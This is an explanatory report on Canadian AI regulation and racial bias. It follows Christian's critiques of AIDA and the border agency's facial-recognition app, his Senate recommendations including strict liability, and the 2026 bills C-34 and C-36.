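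Scassa pointed out that this exemption covered everything under the defence minister's control, including recruitment, not just weapons and spying. The defence department had already contracted for AI to help with hiring. A résumé filter classed as high-impact at a private company could therefore have been exempt at the defence department. The European Union's proposed AI law exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes.

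The government defended the exemption by citing the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is a real safeguard. It requires an assessment of an automated system's effects, and Scassa notes that it covers effects on communities, whereas AIDA defined harm only in terms of individuals. Biometric Update's *Canadian border agency launching immigration app with facial recognition, AWS tech* cites the border agency's algorithmic impact assessment for ReportIn.

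But the directive is a policy that a government can change without asking Parliament. Liauw and Krishnamurthy add that it did not prevent the RCMP from secretly using Clearview AI, in breach of the Privacy Act.

Christian's experience with the border agency also suggests that existing rules did not make it very open. In August 2023, after he criticised the agency in the *Toronto Star*, it contacted him to deny using facial recognition in immigration enforcement. The denial may have been accurate, since the ReportIn app did not launch until 13 November 2024. But according to Biometric Update, the app had been in development since 2021.

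In the November 2024 article *CBSA Border Surveillance*, Christian wrote that the agency had said the app's algorithm would be a trade secret. He had spent 18 months unsuccessfully seeking information about its facial recognition through the Access to Information Act, and had complained to the Information Commissioner. He feared that the app could lead to racialized people being wrongfully detained or deported.

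Christian did not show that ReportIn was biased, and secrecy makes this hard to check. The main risk, unlike that in a police search, is that the app might fail to recognise a Black woman who checks in on time and make it look as though she had not reported. Whether she gets into trouble depends on how often this happens and whether an officer reviews the failure.

Christian argued that keeping the algorithm secret would violate *May v. Ferndale*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision. In that case, the prison service withheld the scoring matrix for a computerised tool it used to review prisoners' security levels. The ruling supports giving people the information they need to challenge a decision about them. But it did not concern a private company's trade secret, so it settles the question less clearly than Christian suggests.

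Removing the exemption would have helped only partly. If ReportIn was high-impact, the agency would have had to test its safeguards and publish a description of them. But the text set out by Austin and colleagues shows that the minister could not have ordered the agency to publish confidential business information, so the algorithm itself could have stayed secret.

### The complaint that AIDA asked too much

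Businesses had the opposite worry, and the companion document acknowledged fears that regulation would be inflexible or stigmatise AI work. Developers told the department they did not want to be responsible for what customers did with their systems, and others warned of overlapping rules. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, objected to relying on the government's explanations when the document had no legal force. Liauw and Krishnamurthy made the same point from the public's perspective.

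The amendments made the act clearer, but their list of high-impact classes was very broad. The employment class included training, so software that picked courses for staff could have been high-impact. The services class covered decisions about the type, cost and priority of services for each individual, so it could have included a shop's personalised discounts or a call centre's queue. The department said low-risk uses would need only minimal safeguards, but a company would still have had to assess its system, keep records and publish a description.

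A narrower list could have reduced that burden without weakening protection against racial bias in hiring or lending, but exempting the border agency did not reduce it.

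## What has Christian asked for since, and what has Canada done?

After prorogation ended AIDA, Christian hoped the next bill would do better for Black Canadians. In his November 2025 article for Policy Options, he wrote that this hope briefly revived when Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. It faded when Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Christian took this to mean that the minister cared far more about AI's economic benefits than about its harms.

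### The task force and the open letter

On 26 September 2025 the government launched an AI Strategy Task Force of 27 people and gave it until the end of October to advise on a new national strategy. Teresa Scassa thought the group "skewed towards industry voices", according to Darpan's *Experts say Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). Christian noticed that none of the 27 members was Black. When he asked Solomon's office, it replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. He then posted the 27 portraits on LinkedIn as a single image, which drew more than 100,000 impressions.

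Christian and other Black academics and professionals also drafted an open letter to Carney and Solomon. Sixty people signed it, and they sent it on 15 October. The podcast Verdicts and Voices quotes its warning that Canada's Black community "bears some of the greatest harms from AI bias". The letter asked for Black members with relevant expertise.

The government added a 28th member, a Black law student, on the day the signatories sent the letter, according to National Magazine's *'A clear act of tokenism'*. The title quotes Christian's description of the appointment. In Policy Options, he objected that the government had passed over many qualified Black experts and appeared to be reacting to criticism. He wrote that the student's inclusion was not the issue.

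The timing is ambiguous evidence for that last point. A government rarely chooses and appoints someone within hours of receiving a letter, so the decision may have come before the letter. But Christian's enquiry and LinkedIn post came even earlier, and either could have prompted the decision.

Christian's article mentions no written answer to the letter. The fullest defence of the appointment came from Greg Fergus, a Black Liberal MP writing for himself in a reply to the article. He said that young people deserve to be included, that Christian should have offered to mentor the student, and that it was unfair to treat the appointment as only a symbol. This is a reasonable defence of the student, but it does not explain why the government appointed no Black expert as well.

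### Christian's refusal to take part

Christian submitted nothing to the public consultation, which closed on 31 October. He wrote that he could not in good conscience do anything to "lend moral legitimacy" to the task force as it stood.

Christian has said that he is one of very few people researching racial bias in AI in Canada, so his abstention deprived the consultation of evidence that few others could have supplied. It also left officials with no proposal of his to accept or reject.

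On the other hand, his submission would have been one among thousands. The Tribune, a student newspaper, reports that the government consulted more than 11,300 people. A government can cite such a number as a sign of public support, whatever the participants wrote. Other critics stayed away for much the same reason. In the *Open letter on Canada's AI strategy* (2025), the signatories refused to "participate in and validate" a process whose outcome they believed the government had already decided. The boycott also got some attention, since a senator later asked Christian about it.

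But he could have protested and taken part at the same time. CUPE (2025), a large public-sector union, told Solomon in a letter that consultation without broader representation lacked legitimacy, and asked for task force members who study bias and discrimination. Christian could have opened a submission with his objection to the task force and then set out the rules he wanted. It is hard to see how anyone could have read that as an endorsement.

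### What he asked the Senate for

Christian testified on 25 March 2026 to the Senate social affairs committee, which was studying the impact of AI in Canada. He made three recommendations in his opening statement.

Christian's first request was for a precautionary approach to AI in high-risk settings, where errors have severe consequences and fall on people who are already disadvantaged. He contrasted the face recognition that unlocks his phone with tools that police and prisons use. Precaution usually means whoever wants to use a system must first show it is safe enough. A police force, for example, would have to show that its face-matching software rarely returned false matches for any racial group at the threshold it planned to use.

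Christian did not say who would judge this or how much evidence would be enough. The standard should depend partly on what the software would replace. Eyewitnesses also misidentify strangers, particularly those of another race, so keeping the software out of use isn't necessarily safer.

His second recommendation was that AI systems "shown to exhibit differential error rates along racial lines" should go through a rigorous impact assessment before deployment. Under this wording, a company that never tested its system for such differences would escape the assessment. The rule would need to require testing first, at least in high-risk settings. It would also need to specify which errors count, because a risk score can be equally accurate for two groups on one measure but not on another.

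The third was a right to transparency and recourse, which would let Canadians know when a public body uses AI in a decision about them, understand how it reached the decision, and challenge it. Christian described three layers of secrecy that now prevent this. Developers do not fully understand how their own systems work, they protect what they do know as proprietary information, and government departments often don't disclose that they use the systems at all. He told National Magazine that he knew of at least eight cases in which immigration authorities had tried to revoke someone's refugee status after a face match, which refugees cannot dispute unless they know about it.

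In response to senators' questions, Christian also asked that the designers of a system explain how it corrects for data from police or courts that have dealt with some communities more than others. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another with the same amount of crime. They will probably record more crime there, and a program trained on those records will send police back there. Christian accepted that an explanation would not fully solve the problem, but it would show that the designer had noticed it.

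He also asked for more research funding, saying he had had little success with the three main federal research agencies. His next project, with a grant from the Canada Race Relations Foundation, was to include an Edmonton police pilot that puts facial recognition in officers' body cameras.

These proposals are much more specific than his 2024 letter. They share AIDA's basic design of concentrating on the riskiest uses of AI. The largest difference is that Christian wanted the rules to cover public bodies, which AIDA mostly exempted.

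### The argument for strict liability

Senator Marilou McPhedran asked Christian whether he would start by banning some uses of AI, creating a legal duty of care, or introducing a liability regime. He first said that Canada needed all three. When pressed, he chose strict liability for AI in high-risk settings.

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. The person still has to prove the harm and its cause. AIDA offered nothing similar, because it gave injured people no right to sue.

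Christian assumes that most developers act in good faith and test their products. Even so, he said, an AI tool often changes after its release, because it keeps learning from data and may pick up behaviour that nobody saw in testing. A developer could therefore take every reasonable precaution and still sell something that later harms people. Negligence law would then give the victims little recourse. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to keep monitoring the product after the sale.

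Christian wanted strict liability to cover developers as well as users. People wrongly arrested after a false face match have sued police departments in the US, but he told senators that no developer of the software had yet had to pay. He also said companies offer police free trials, then start charging once officers rely on the product. Jason Lewis, a Concordia University professor on the same panel, also supported strict liability but did not share Christian's faith in developers' intentions.

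Many AI systems do not learn in the way Christian described. A typical face-matching program stays fixed after release until the supplier issues a new version, but the conditions of use can change. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and police enlarge the database from 100,000 photographs to 10 million, the average number of false matches per search rises from 0.1 to 10. This still supports the monitoring after release that Christian wanted, but it weakens the case for making the developer pay for every error, because the user chose the database and often the match threshold too.

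Causation is a bigger difficulty, and strict liability does not remove it. A wrongful arrest involves at least a few identifiable steps, and a court can decide how much each contributed. The software suggests a name, an officer relies on it, and a judge may approve a warrant. Discrimination in hiring is much harder to link to one person's loss. The résumé filter in the earlier example shortlists 30% of white applicants and 24% of equally qualified Black applicants. Out of 100 Black applicants, it rejects 76, of whom 70 would have been rejected even at the white rate. The other six lost a place because of bias, but nobody can tell which six they are. Each rejected applicant has about an 8% chance of being one of them, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

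A law could deal with this by allowing claims on behalf of a group or by presuming causation when a company has failed to test its system. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products treats software as a product and lets courts presume a causal link in some technically complex cases. But it compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, not for discrimination alone.

Another objection to strict liability is that developers might withdraw useful products or charge much more for them. A company that sells a medical tool would pay for the tool's mistakes but earn nothing extra for the mistakes it prevented. If the tool diagnosed Black patients better than their doctors did, withdrawing it would hurt the people Christian wants to protect. Small firms would also find it harder than large ones to get insurance. Losing police face searches would be less worrying, because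 a false match can jail an innocent person and officers have other ways to investigate. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for a short list of uses like police face searches, where the police and the supplier would share the cost according to what each controlled.

### What Canada has done in 2026

BetaKit's *Canada's AI regulation will be "airtight" on bias, racism, and hate* reports that Solomon promised rules that would be light where innovation needed room and "airtight" on all three harms. He was speaking at a breakfast in Ottawa, some time after the national strategy had missed its original deadline of the end of 2025. He added that the government was looking closely at algorithmic transparency, which could help reveal built-in bias. This was a marked change of tone from "over-indexing", but the article mentions no specific rule on bias and no date for one.

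The strategy, *AI for All*, appeared in June 2026. In *Without Black Voices, Canada's AI Strategy Is Already Broken*, Hermon Afowork objected that it claimed to serve all Canadians although the task force behind it lacked Black representation. Afowork was taking up a complaint Christian had made eight months earlier. A strategy creates no legal duties, so whether the government keeps Solomon's promise depends on legislation. The government introduced two relevant bills, also in June.

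Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, came first, on 10 June. It would place a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, and a new Digital Safety Commission would review their plans for keeping children safe. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), social media companies could not offer accounts to under-16s until the Commission approved their plans. This is close to the precaution Christian asked for, since a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can offer the accounts. But the bill applies it to children's use of social media, and he was talking about police, prisons and immigration.

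The bill would address one form of racism by requiring platforms to deal with hate speech in their safety plans. Hateful posts are a different problem from software that misidentifies Black women or marks down Black job applicants. The bill also relies on a regulator, whereas Christian would rely on lawsuits. MediaPolicy.ca describes the bill's purpose as preventing harm so that parents don't have to sue technology companies afterwards.

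C-34 has also drawn a criticism that was made of AIDA. The law professor Michael Geist wrote that it leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports one MP's defence that settling them all in the text would take 1,500 pages. On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so this bill is much more likely to pass than AIDA was.

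Solomon introduced Bill C-36, a new privacy law for business, on 15 June. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the bill contains nothing like AIDA. It includes rights concerning automated decisions, with fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). These rights resemble Christian's third recommendation, but he asked for rights that apply to public bodies, and Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) says the bill covers private organisations. It might help someone refused a mortgage by a bank's model, but not a refugee misidentified by the immigration department's software.

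Geist expects no improvement in the transparency of automated decisions until 2030 at the earliest. In July, the bill was still awaiting debate at second reading (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). Christian's Senate testimony came before both bills, so his recommendations are not a response to either.

For federal departments, the main safeguard is still the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions. The Treasury Board published a first public register of federal AI systems in November 2025. People can use the register to find out that a department uses AI, but not whether AI played a part in their own case.

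In July 2026 the government opened a consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 22 September. One question was how to improve public access to information about what AI systems can and cannot do, according to Global News' *Is it AI or human?*. That information could include error rates for each racial group, the evidence Christian's second recommendation needs. Other participants had different priorities. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) proposed that companies disclose their safety policies, the works they train on and official demands for users' data. In *Advancing AI transparency*, the Canadian Bar Association argued for matching requirements to risk rather than labelling every use of AI. Under that approach, a police face search would need far more disclosure than a program that drafts emails.
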